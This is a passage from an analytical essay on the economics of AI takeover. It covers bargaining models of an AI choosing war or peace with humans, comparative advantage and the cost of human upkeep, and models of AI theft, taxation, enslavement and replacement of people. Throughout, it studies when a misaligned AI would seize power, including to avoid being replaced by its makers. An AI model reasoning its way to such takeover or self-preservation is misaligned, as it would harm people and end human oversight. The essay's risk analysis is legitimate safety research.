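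Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet these conditions or come close, but he is less sure how far ahead those AIs will look. Many tasks people want done are short, but some are long, such as managing a pension or helping a company grow over five years.

Whether an AI that meets these conditions will seize power depends on its incentives. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with 10 million dollars, but would then have to live abroad under another identity. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith calls these satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion, and they correspond to $N$, $S$, $C$ and $F$ in the inequality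 that compared an AI's best rogue option with its best lawful one.

An AI's ambition to take over depends on what it would win. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith imagines someone who would happily accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but can get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed allies with different goals would also have to share what it won with them.

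Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky present it, avoids most of these complications by assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would gain an enormous amount for little effort, and it may even find a way to take over without damaging what it stands to gain. If takeover is harder, or possible in only a few ways, predicting what the AI will do requires knowing much more about its motives and alternatives.

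One reader thought Barnett was denying that takeover would be easy, since losses from war and the risk of defeat are what make it hard. Barnett disagreed, saying that a takeover could be easy and still leave the AI one paperclip worse off than not trying. Fearon's model supports his logic, because an AI that is certain to win will still accept any share above $1-d$, where $d$ is what it would lose by fighting. But humans then get at most $d$, so the peace that Barnett predicts is worth less to them the less the AI loses by fighting.

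An AI's inhibitions could greatly improve these terms. If the AI with a 99 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 1 percent of everything also dislikes violence as much as losing 30 percent of everything, war is worth only about 68 percent of everything to it, and humans could keep up to 32 percent. Without that dislike, making the war twice as destructive would raise humans' maximum share only from 2 percent to 3. Carlsmith would both shape what AIs want and limit what they can do. Societies prevent crime similarly, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

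### The size of the prize, rival AIs and replacement

Some of Barnett's critics reply that the prize could be far larger than anything a war on Earth would destroy. An AI able to collect the energy of whole stars might consider a 50-year setback from war negligible. In the model, this makes $d$ extremely small. Suppose the Earth holds a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and a war would ruin half the Earth. An AI certain to win would then give up at most one two-billionth of those resources for peace.

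That tiny fraction is still worth half the Earth, so a larger prize does not reduce what the AI would give up to avoid the war. But it does make the bargain very fragile, because the two sides would have to agree on the AI's chance of winning to within about one part in two billion, and even the slightest suspicion that humans might later interfere with the AI's expansion could outweigh everything it saved by keeping the peace. On the other hand, an AI with a 1 percent chance of defeat would be risking 1 percent of everything it might ever have, which is worth far more than the Earth. A huge prize therefore favours war only if victory is almost certain or peace puts the prize at risk.

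An AI that makes peace with humans could lose what it gains, because humans can build more AIs. Even people too weak to fight might create a rival with different goals, which undermines Barnett's argument that an AI would have little to gain from defeating them. Suppose the whole world is worth 1 to the AI, and there is a 5 percent chance that such a rival will take whatever the AI gains in peace. If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war and expects losses of 0.01 from fighting, war is worth 0.98 to it. A peace deal that gave it the whole world would be worth only 0.95, so humans could not offer enough to prevent war. With these odds of winning and losses from fighting, a deal is possible only if the risk from rivals is below about 2 percent.

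Humans could promise not to build rival AIs, but a single laboratory could break the promise in secret. The AI would want to inspect or control every laboratory, and humans who agreed to this would give up much of the power they had made peace to keep. The threat of new rivals gives an AI less reason to attack humans if it already has many AI competitors, as Barnett expects, because defeating humans would leave those competitors in place.

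Power can also shift against the AI if its makers intend to replace it. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning now and none in the second period. With the same stakes and destruction as in the earlier two-period example, fighting now is worth $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 0.54$ to it. If it expects to get nothing after its replacement, it will wait only if humans give it at least 54 percent of everything in the first period. Humans are unlikely to offer that much to a system they are about to retire. If its chance of winning were only 1 percent, it would still require nearly 2 percent of everything in that period.

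Humans could spread their concessions over time by promising to devote resources to the AI's goals after it retires. In the example, 27 percent in each period would be enough. But humans would be the stronger side by then, so the AI would have to trust them to keep their promise. Legal rights for AIs, which Barnett favours, might make that promise easier to believe.

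## Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping humans

In the bargaining model, the only gain from peace is avoiding the damage of war. Trade could add to that gain if humans kept making things the AI wanted. Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to think humans could do so, even if the AI were better at everything.

### Ricardo's result

In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is more productive in every industry. The gains come from comparative advantage, the ability to make a good at a lower opportunity cost than a trading partner.

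As an invented example, suppose one unit of compute (computing power and the machines it controls) can make either 100 designs or 100 parts in a day, while a human can make either 1 design or 10 parts. The AI that owns the compute gives up one design for each part it makes, while the human gives up only a tenth of a design. If they trade at half a design per part, the human can make 10 parts and sell them for 5 designs, 4 more than the human could have made alone. The AI gets the 10 parts for 5 designs, instead of the 10 designs it would have given up to make them itself. Together they gain 9 designs a day.

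Some people argue that an AI would keep humans because even a superintelligence has opportunity costs. The argument requires only that the AI have something better to do than work humans could do for it, such as making parts. The AI doesn't need to like them. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare the question of whether an AI would keep humans to whether people would keep ants that could do something useful for them.

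Dealing with humans also takes resources, which the simple example leaves out. If the AI used 0.09 units of compute a day to instruct each human and check the parts, it would give up 9 designs and lose the whole gain.

### What the human's land could run instead

Ricardo's example also ignores the fact that humans need land and energy, which have opportunity costs of their own. Let $u$ be the number of units of compute that one human's upkeep could run. An AI that took those resources would get $100u$ more designs a day. It would lose the human's parts, but these save it at most 9 designs, because the human could make 1 design alone and won't work for less than that. So replacing the human pays better than trading whenever

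$$100u > 9, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad u > 0.09.$$

This condition comes from arithmetic on the invented numbers and is not part of Ricardo's theorem. If each part trades for half a design, the AI saves only 5 designs a day and the threshold is 0.05.

The threshold also falls as the AI improves. Suppose better technology lets a unit of compute make 1,000 designs or 1,000 parts a day. The AI still gives up one design per part, so the human keeps the same comparative advantage and saves the AI at most 9 designs. But the AI could now make ten times as many designs with the human's land, so it gains by replacing the human if $u$ is above 0.009. Ricardo's result doesn't capture this change because it depends only on the ratio of designs to parts, not on how much the AI can produce with the land.

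Nobody knows the value of $u$, but a rough calculation suggests it may not be small. A human body uses about 100 watts. Ordinary crops turn less than 1 percent of the sunlight they receive into food, so feeding one person takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that are 20 percent efficient would turn that sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run one or two of today's most powerful AI chips. Whether replacing the person with chips would be profitable depends on how much useful work the chips could do.

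Seizing the land would also bring the risks and losses that Barnett emphasises. But the AI would face these only once, and it would benefit from the land every day. If $u$ is 0.5, replacing a human would give the AI at least 41 extra designs a day, so it would recover a loss of 10,000 designs per human within about eight months.

### Horses and colonised peoples

Horses are the usual example of workers that came to cost more to keep than their work was worth. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924, as engines took over hauling and ploughing. He points out that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered its feed.

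The same can happen to the human in the example. If $u$ is 0.5, the land that feeds one person would rent for 50 designs a day, because an AI could make that many with it. The human's 10 parts are worth at most 10 designs, so a human who had to rent the land would starve despite keeping a comparative advantage in parts. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that Ricardo's principle alone does not guarantee new jobs, and that the going wage for much human labour could be below subsistence.

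A human who already owned land could live on it whatever wages were, provided that nobody took it. This is the biggest difference between people and horses, which never owned land. But Yudkowsky discusses people who did have land in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a 2024 essay that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute reposted from Twitter. He argues that Ricardo's law does not imply that Europeans arriving in the Americas would get richer by trading peacefully with the inhabitants than by taking their land, since the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

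Europeans bought furs from Native Americans on a large scale for centuries and still took most of their land. The trade benefited both sides, but it did not stop the stronger side from wanting the land the weaker side lived on. Barnett's reply that AI systems will inherit human laws is therefore an argument about who would prevent such a seizure, and it doesn't rely on comparative advantage.

Years before Yudkowsky's essay, writers on AI risk had made the related point that an AI might value trade highly and still prefer to eliminate humans, because it could replace them with better trading partners. Ricardo compares trading with a given partner to not trading, and does not consider replacing that partner. An AI with enough power might instead keep humans alive and take what they produced, but it would then need them to stay productive.

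### Byrnes's criticisms of economists

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that training in economics makes it harder to think about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term to mean a combination of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as starting companies, doing research and learning new trades.

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes argues that two well-supported economic principles conflict when applied to AGI. The first is that there is no fixed "lump of labour". When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, so wages do not fall for long. The second is that manufacturers get better with practice. When demand for a product grows, firms build more factories and the price eventually falls. AGI would be a worker that factories can produce, so the first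 principle implies that its labour will stay valuable, and the second that it will become cheap.

The prediction about price matters to humans because AGI would compete with them for jobs. Byrnes guesses, based on how much computation a human brain does, that running an AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour. If that is right, and the AGI does a job as well as a person, nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour to do it.

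Without saying which principle would prevail, Byrnes expects the supply of AGI and the demand for it to keep pushing each other up, with the price at any moment depending on which is growing faster. The economy would then more than double every year, which most economists do not find credible. He calls this a trilemma because it is nearly impossible to believe in stable wages, falling manufacturing costs and ordinary growth all at once.

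Byrnes's later post, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, criticises economists' thinking about AI more broadly. He argues that they tend to class AGI as capital rather than labour because it is not human, although it would find its own work and adapt to new jobs as workers do. They also expect markets to reach equilibrium, and they treat GDP growth as a measure of how much the world is changing. Byrnes thinks their most serious mistake is to focus on trades that benefit both sides and forget that one side can sometimes gain more by killing the other and taking its property.

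Readers defended the economists. One pointed out that a market can clear at every moment while prices and quantities keep changing, and that economists have many models of this. The same reader expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow growth, because the scarcest input limits how fast output can grow. Byrnes answered that such shortages would not last, since people or AGIs would redesign products to avoid a scarce component, and that the brain needs nothing rarer than sugar, water and oxygen for human-level thinking. This is a good argument about what is eventually possible, but redesigning the chip industry around new materials could take many years, and human labour would stay valuable in the meantime.

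The reader also thought that economists ignore AI coups because they don't expect AI to be capable of one, not because their textbooks mislead them. Byrnes was complaining about economists who cannot conceive of AGI at all, not those who doubt that it will arrive soon, though he accepted that many people in other fields cannot conceive of it either.

### Wages when compute can do all work

Some economists have taken up the assumption that Byrnes accuses them of avoiding. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo asks what happens to wages once computers can do every kind of work and the amount of compute keeps growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has advised Anthropic since May 2025.

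He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow without expanding supplementary work, which he suggests includes hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. In his model, compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

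Restrepo argues that AI would also do any essential task that humans do. If humans alone did it, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the economy would soon be badly short of it. Because the AI does the task too, the relative price of what humans and AI produce comes to equal the AI's own opportunity cost. Ricardo's theory allows for this when one trading partner is much larger than the other, although it might lead one to expect that humans and AI would each specialise.

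In the example of designs and parts, AI owners need far more parts than humans can make, so they make parts as well, and competition among them raises the price to one design per part. The human now earns 10 designs a day, twice as many as before. But the AI could make the same parts by giving up 10 designs, so it gains nothing by hiring the human. Although the wage is as high as it can be, any other use for the human's land would make replacing the human profitable.

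In Restrepo's model, wages can be no higher than

$$W = A \times \text{CEU},$$

where $A$ is the value of what one unit of compute produces and CEU, the "compute-equivalent units" of a worker's skill, is the amount of compute needed to do the same work. The human who makes 10 parts a day saves a tenth of a unit of compute and earns what a tenth of a unit earns. Wages do not fall to zero, because compute used to replace a person is not available for anything else. Restrepo finds that they are even higher on average than in an economy without AGI. But they stop growing while the economy continues to grow, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

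By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second, and all the world's computers might one day perform $10^{54}$. Eight billion people would then account for less than one part in $10^{26}$ of the total. He puts the present total for computers at $10^{21}$, using an estimate from 2023 that is almost certainly too low by now. That equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which supports the defenders' reply that compute will stay scarce. While it is this scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave most jobs to people.

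According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo concluded that most human work isn't important enough to automate. In his model, some jobs stay human because so many people are available to do them that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile, so the conclusion may not be reassuring for workers.

Other models predict worse outcomes for workers. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages rise while AGI helps people do their jobs, then stagnate or collapse once it replaces them, so rising wages early on would not be good evidence about the long run. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) predicts that human wages will fall to zero as AGI capital grows without limit, but this result does not hold in general. In the usual version of such a model, doubling every input doubles output, and adding machines can shrink labour's share of income to almost nothing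 without lowering the wage. Wages fall if something else that people and machines both need becomes scarce.

Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, identify what that might be. They note that his results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Adding land to the model shows why this matters. Suppose the economy's output is

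$$Y = T^{0.3}(Q + 0.1H)^{0.7},$$

where $T$ is land, $Q$ is compute, and each of $H$ humans does the work of a tenth of a unit of compute. If compute already does nearly all the work and then grows a thousandfold on the same land, the wage falls to about an eighth of what it was, while the rent on land rises about 126-fold. A day's wage then rents a thousandth as much land as before. People who lived on wages would eventually be unable to afford the land that fed them, even though everyone still had a job and nobody had broken a law.

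Neil Thompson and colleagues also question whether today's workers would gain from the transition even if land were not scarce. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers now start from a partly automated economy, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. But Thompson and colleagues expect the change to be slow in many jobs. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the price of automation halved every year. Scarce compute could therefore protect wages for a long time, but takeover arguments about superintelligence are about what happens after that protection ends.

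### Demand for work by humans

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, thinks AI will not displace people the way engines displaced horses. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, he argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and become more productive as AI workers multiply. He also expects humans to control the wealth that automation creates and to spend it on human pursuits.

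People already pay for human work that machines could do better. Computers are unbeatable at chess, but audiences watch humans play in tournaments. Neil Thompson and colleagues make the same point about athletes, whose struggle is much of what spectators pay to see. One of Byrnes's readers also mentioned personal entourages, handmade goods and jobs the law reserves for people, such as jury duty.

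Byrnes replied that this demand comes from other humans, so it moves money between people without adding to the total. Suppose people begin with savings of 100, spend 90 percent of their money on one another's services each year and use the rest to buy goods from AI systems. If they sell nothing to AI systems and own none of the businesses that AI systems run, they will have about 35 left after ten years. Human work can support people for longer only if money also flows from AI systems to humans. It could if humans owned those businesses, as Tabarrok expects, but then their income would depend on capital and not on comparative advantage.

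A misaligned AI might also want some human work, but there is little reason to expect this. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would not pay extra for handmade ones. The demand for human work is therefore a better reply to the fear of unemployment in an economy that humans still own than to the fear of a takeover.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Even if humans have nothing to sell that is worth the cost of their upkeep, an AI might leave them alone because they use so few of the available resources. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress argue that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay is mainly a reply to them.

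Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. To spare Earth, the AI would have to leave a gap in the collectors and give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollar fortune is about 77 dollars. Being rich does not make Arnault give 77 dollars to anyone who asks, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for an AI to behave differently.

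Humans could not expect to pay for the sunlight either. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a single cookie for 77 dollars. Even if Arnault would get 77 dollars' worth of enjoyment from it, he could buy one for less elsewhere. An AI could likewise get more of what it wanted by using the sunlight than by trading it to humans.

The argument depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building AIs until one does, because if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would consider it a failed product and build another. He adds that an AI with modest wants might build a more ambitious one to do its work, though Gans would answer that a prudent AI would be afraid to do so.

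The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth also understates what an AI would give up by leaving Earth alone during the period when humans would be most at risk. It applies to an AI that already uses the rest of that output. An AI that had just become able to take over would have little besides Earth to work with, so leaving Earth alone could slow its expansion greatly.

Defenders can reply that an AI would need only a very weak reason to spare humans, because doing so would take such a small share of its resources. If it divided its resources among its goals in proportion to how much it valued them, and gave human survival more than one part in 2.2 billion of the total weight, it would leave the gap. It could keep people alive with far less energy by feeding them itself. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies need about 800 billion watts, which is a few millionths of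 the sunlight that reaches Earth. He uses this figure to argue that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive without a large solar system, so the case for human survival doesn't depend on the solar system's size.

He also argues that a faint and random generosity would not help. Arnault could afford fewer than three billion gifts of 77 dollars, and there are far more possible things to spend 77 dollars on, so any particular one would probably miss out. This argument is less convincing for an AI that learned from human writing and whose makers tried to make it care about people, because humans would not be a random candidate for its generosity. But if its concern for people were faint, it might settle for much less than eight billion free people, such as a small protected population or a stored record of human DNA.

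An AI that spared humans might lose more from the risk that they would build a rival AI than from the sunlight it left them. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, it would count even a one-in-a-million chance of such a rival taking everything as a loss more than 2,000 times as large as the missing sunlight.

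## Predation by an AI that no one can punish

An AI with nothing to fear from humans might still keep them alive to take part of what they produce. Henry Thompson built his November 2025 paper around this possibility. He sets aside Gans's doubt that a misaligned AI could control its helpers, then weakens humanity's position step by step and asks whether the AI would still leave people anything. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) revises the paper but keeps its conclusions.

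### Theft that humans can punish

In the first case, governments are still strong enough to punish the AI. They could fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, cut off its internet access or keep a bond it had posted for good behaviour. As in the zinc example, these punishments deter the AI only if the threat is credible. Thompson grants that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

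That tolerance could be riskier with an AI than with ordinary thieves. Suppose each punishment uses up resources worth 5. People would punish a theft of 100 but not a theft of 4, so the AI could take 100 in 25 small steps without being punished. People might notice the pattern and punish an early theft to deter later ones, but Thompson's first case is a single encounter, so it includes neither the pattern nor that response. By the time the total loss was obvious, the AI might have used its gains to put itself beyond punishment.

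### Rivals that humans can flee to

In the second case, no one can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas and cannot rob one another. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. This resembles Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of local government, in which residents choose between towns based on their taxes and services.

The local AI now has a middle option, which Thompson calls skimming, where it takes little enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, people leave for good, so it has to weigh one large haul against smaller ones every year. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

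This works only if people can take with them what the AI wants. A programmer can leave with her skills, but nobody can move a zinc deposit or a farm. People also need a rival that would treat them better, perhaps because it is more benevolent or has less use for zinc. If the AIs agreed to turn refugees away, people would be as trapped as under a single ruler.

### The settled ruler

In Thompson's third case there is no exit, either because one AI is far stronger than the rest or because they all collude. He relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who asked why people might prefer a permanent thief to a passing one. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) describes Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who divided up much of China in the 1920s. Like the others, Feng taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but he also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a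 large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, but a settled ruler who leaves his subjects part of their output can tax them again next year. He therefore gains by protecting them from other thieves, and even by paying for public works that make them more productive. Olson calls the ruler's stake in their output an "encompassing interest", and compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle, not to a wolf preying on elk.

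The ruler still takes as much as he can get. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and every percentage point of tax lowers their output by 1. A 50 percent tax then brings in the most revenue. Output falls to 50, the ruler takes 25, and his subjects keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without him. A 60 percent tax would bring in only 24.

Thompson puts an AI in the ruler's place. Let $S$ be what it gains by taking everything once, $T$ the yearly tax it can collect if it holds back, and $s$ its yearly gain after it has ruined people, who then have less reason or less capacity to produce. With a discount factor of $\delta$, taxing forever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$ and taking everything is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$. The AI prefers to tax when

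$$\delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

Suppose an AI can either tax people for $T = 6$ every year or take everything, which yields $S = 10$ in the first year and $s = 2$ in each later year. It taxes if its discount factor is above 0.5. At 0.9, taxing is worth 60 to it and taking everything is worth 28, so it taxes. At 0.4, taxing is worth 10 and taking everything is worth about 11.3, so it ruins people for the first year's haul. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals will skim, except that $s$ is then what it still earns after people have fled.

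### How patient the AI would be

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because an AI that can back itself up has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. But the AI must also expect to stay in power long enough to receive the future payoffs. Suppose it values next year's payoff at 99 percent of this year's, but sees a 50 percent chance each year that a rival or a successor will displace it. Its effective discount factor is then 0.495, which is just too low to meet the condition.

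Olson saw the same problem in human rulers. An autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. An autocrat with no reason to care about future output behaves like a roving bandit. Olson therefore thinks subjects who said "long live the king" often had good reason to mean it.

The condition also complicates one precaution developers might take, which is to make their systems short-sighted. An AI that cares only about the next few minutes has little use for power, as Carlsmith noted, so it would probably be less likely to seek control. But if it gained control anyway, perhaps because people handed it over, it would have less reason than any other AI to leave them something for next year.

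Thompson suggests that a patient AI might commit to a limit on what it takes, such as a fixed tax rate or a capped share, because people who felt secure would produce more. But they might not feel secure, because, as Olson argues, an autocrat's promises are never completely credible when nobody in the society can enforce them. An AI that no one can punish has the same problem. It would have to build the limit into itself in a way that people could check, but people cannot yet read the goals of far simpler systems.

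Rulers also may not behave as the theory predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that settled rulers are so much better than roving ones, because much of Olson's argument treats them as something like profit-maximisers, whereas real ones have included Stalin and Mao. An AI that wanted only paperclips might fit the assumption better than Stalin did, since it would have no ideology to impose and no use for a purge that lowered output. But it would also not hesitate to get rid of people who were no longer profitable.

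### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people. This might happen if many AIs each had a weak hold on the same territory, so that none could count on collecting tax the next year. Such an AI seems bound to steal whatever it finds.

His answer comes from the economist Peter Leeson's research on nineteenth-century west central Africa. In *Trading with Bandits* (2007), Leeson describes caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, that travelled inland for ivory, beeswax and rubber. The traders controlled the supply of guns, and most villages had no defences, so a caravan could often take what it wanted. Villagers rarely travelled far and had little hope of catching thieves who fled to the coast.

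Villagers protected themselves by keeping so little in stock that a caravan would find hardly anything worth the journey to plunder. But a caravan could pay in advance, with cloth, tobacco or alcohol, for tusks and rubber that the villagers had not yet collected, and return for them later. The villagers usually consumed the payment soon, so the traders could not steal it back. One European traveller reported that traders waited months or years for their debtors to deliver. The debts also gave traders a reason to keep the villagers alive and to deter other caravans from attacking them.

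In Thompson's version, people produce only enough to live on unless the AI pays first. The AI will pay first if its discount factor over the wait for delivery is at least $I/E$, where $E$ is the value to the AI of trading with people and $I$ is the value of ignoring them. If $E$ is 5 and $I$ is 3, the threshold is 0.6. A less patient AI ignores people, and they stay at subsistence.

Thompson's payoffs contradict his claim that human welfare gets worse with each case. People whom the AI pays in advance do as well as people with a government to protect them. They do better than people under the single ruler in the previous case, partly because Thompson lets them withhold their output but gives the ruler's subjects no choices.

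Both credit models also understate the temptation to default. They give people the same benefit from the advance whether or not they do the work, which ignores the effort that defaulting saves. Suppose the advance is worth 10 to people, producing the zinc takes effort worth 4, and the AI could seize only 2 from them if they defaulted. They would end up with 6 by delivering and 8 by defaulting, so an AI that foresaw this would not make the advance. It could solve the problem by threatening a worse penalty than seizing goods. Leeson notes that when one African chief failed to repay his debt, a trader named Hassani took ten men and ten goats.

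Credit protects only goods that do not exist yet, so it could not protect people from capture. Leeson finds that sources rarely mention credit agreements in the first half of the nineteenth century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade. Such agreements became common in the second half, after the law had banned slave trading in Angola in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. Villages that held their wealth as people and livestock remained exposed to theft by impatient caravans. They charged patient caravans tribute, which helped make up for these losses.

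A misaligned AI might be more like the slave traders than the ivory traders. Much of what it would want, such as farmland, power stations and zinc ore, already exists. The caravans needed villagers to gather rubber from the forest and could not stay to supervise them. An AI with mining machines would not need people to dig the zinc, and one with cameras and armed robots could stay and force people to dig it.

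### The three conditions and a missing one

Thompson's three conditions for the very worst outcome are no credible sanctions, no exit and a short-sighted AI. The first two tend to have the same cause, because an AI with a decisive strategic advantage is beyond punishment and also leaves people no safe rival to flee to. This link makes the outcome more likely. If each condition had a 30 percent chance and all three were independent, the chance of all three would be under 3 percent. If the first two always came together, it would be 9 percent.

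The list also depends on the assumption that human output stays valuable to the AI. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, but, as in the example of designs and parts, people can have that advantage and still produce less than machines could with the same land. Olson recognised a similar limit in human history. He writes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them.

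### When the land is worth more without people

Changing one term in Thompson's condition shows how much depends on this assumption. He has the AI earn only $s$ a year after it has ruined people. Let it instead earn $r$ a year from the land once humans are gone, after paying for the machines that replace them. It then prefers to tax only if

$$T \ge (1-\delta)S + \delta r.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of $S$ and $r$. $S$ is larger than $T$ because taking everything at once yields more than a year's tax. If $r$ is at least as large as $T$, the average exceeds $T$ for every discount factor between 0 and 1, and the AI does better without people however patient it is. This replacement test is simple arithmetic on Thompson's model and does not appear in his paper. The table applies it with $S$ at 10 and $T$ at 6.

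| Yearly value of the land without people ($r$) | Discount factor needed for the AI to tax |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 or more | None is high enough |

Once $r$ exceeds $T$, an AI's patience no longer protects people. If $r$ is 8, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing people at 60 and replacing them at 82. With a discount factor of 0.1, the values are about 6.7 and 10.9, so the patient AI gains much more by replacing people. If a superintelligence would be patient, as Thompson argues, it would therefore have a stronger incentive to replace them.

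Getting rid of people might also use up resources. If it used up 6, the AI's first-year gain would fall from 10 to 4, less than a year's tax. With $r$ at 8, the AI would then replace people only if its discount factor were above 0.5. A short-sighted AI would then be safer than a patient one, because it would not make the investment.

Nobody knows what $r$ would be, but it would probably start low. People run the mines, factories and power stations that an AI's machines would need, so an AI that removed people early would ruin itself. Thompson's argument is strongest for this period, which might last a long time. But $r$ rises as machines improve. If it began at 2 and grew by 20 percent a year while $T$ stayed at 6, it would overtake $T$ in just over six years. A far-sighted AI could tax people in the meantime and spend the revenue on machines to replace them.

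The rulers in Olson's account had no such option, because soldiers and courts lived on what peasants grew. Many landlords in the Scottish Highlands did have it, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries they evicted their tenants because sheep brought in more than rent. According to the theory, long-term property rights should make an owner protective, but these landlords had such rights and used them to clear the land. The tenants could at least move to the coast or emigrate.

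### Slavery, indifference and what counts as a takeover

Thompson treats enslavement as a variant of the taxing ruler. An AI that owned people's output without paying them a market wage would still want them to be productive. If it were patient, it might give them food, healthcare and education, and it would avoid torture that reduced output. He calls its self-interest a "shield against gratuitous cruelty". But self-interest would not prevent cruelty that raised output, or protect people who needed more care than their future work was worth, such as the very old, unless neglecting them made everyone else work less.

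Thompson also considers an AI that supplies all its own needs and has no interest in human goods. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm people as a by-product of its work, as a factory pollutes a river. He suggests that people could bribe it to do less harm, and that the more harm it did, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they would have to offer something the AI valued more than what it would give up by avoiding the harm, and a self-sufficient AI might not value anything they had.

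An AI that enslaves people, or taxes people who cannot leave, has still taken over, since it rules them against their will. Rival AIs that skim from people have jointly taken over for the same reason. Thompson counts these outcomes as avoiding catastrophe because people survive and keep part of what they make. Researchers who study existential risk often define catastrophe differently. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* predicts that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100 and gives extinction as one example. Permanent rule by an AI that taxes people would be another.

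Thompson therefore concedes more of the takeover argument than his optimism suggests. In his second and third cases, he assumes that the AI earns more by skimming or taxing than by buying, so it never trades and premise 5 is true. He disputes only how much it would take. The last case is the only one in which he gives a reason for a very strong AI to pay, and it depends on people being able to withhold work that the AI needs and cannot force them to do.

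The long life that makes an AI patient would also make its rule harder to end. Olson writes that autocrats can survive even when they cause terrible suffering, and that they often fall for other reasons, such as a succession crisis. He thinks democracy is most likely to emerge where no leader is strong enough to overpower the others, as in England after its seventeenth-century civil wars. An AI that could restore itself from backups and had no equal would be unlikely to face a succession crisis or rivals it couldn't overpower.

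## Property rights and law as a restraint on AI

Olson's settled ruler spares his subjects because he expects to tax them again next year. Some economists and legal scholars think AIs would have a further reason to leave people's property alone, because AIs would need laws to deal with one another. If the same laws protected humans, an AI that robbed people would put its own property at risk.

### Humans as retired owners

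Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). When he asked his students what kind of robots they would want, most chose weak, short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status. Experts at a then-recent workshop cared most about giving robots the right values. Hanson thought both groups overlooked the importance of law. He argued that someone who had to move to another country would look for a place where people would trade with them and not rob them, rather than choose based on how weak the inhabitants were or what values they professed.

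Hanson would want robots to be as capable as possible until they are vastly more capable than people, provided they settle disputes by law. After that, humans would be like people choosing a country to retire in. Their skills would be worth little, so they would live on income from what they owned. He expects this income to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world if robots use the same law among themselves as with humans.

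The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* tries to explain why powerful AIs would keep to such a law even if they did not care about people. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law prevents this when a very large group commits to siding with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must then persuade a majority (weighted by power) to change sides, and each person they approach might report them. A successful robbery would also make the next one easier to organise, so many potential robbers have reason to fear becoming victims later.

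This argument requires power to be spread out. An agent stronger than everyone else combined holds a majority of the power by itself, so the argument does not apply to an AI with a decisive strategic advantage.

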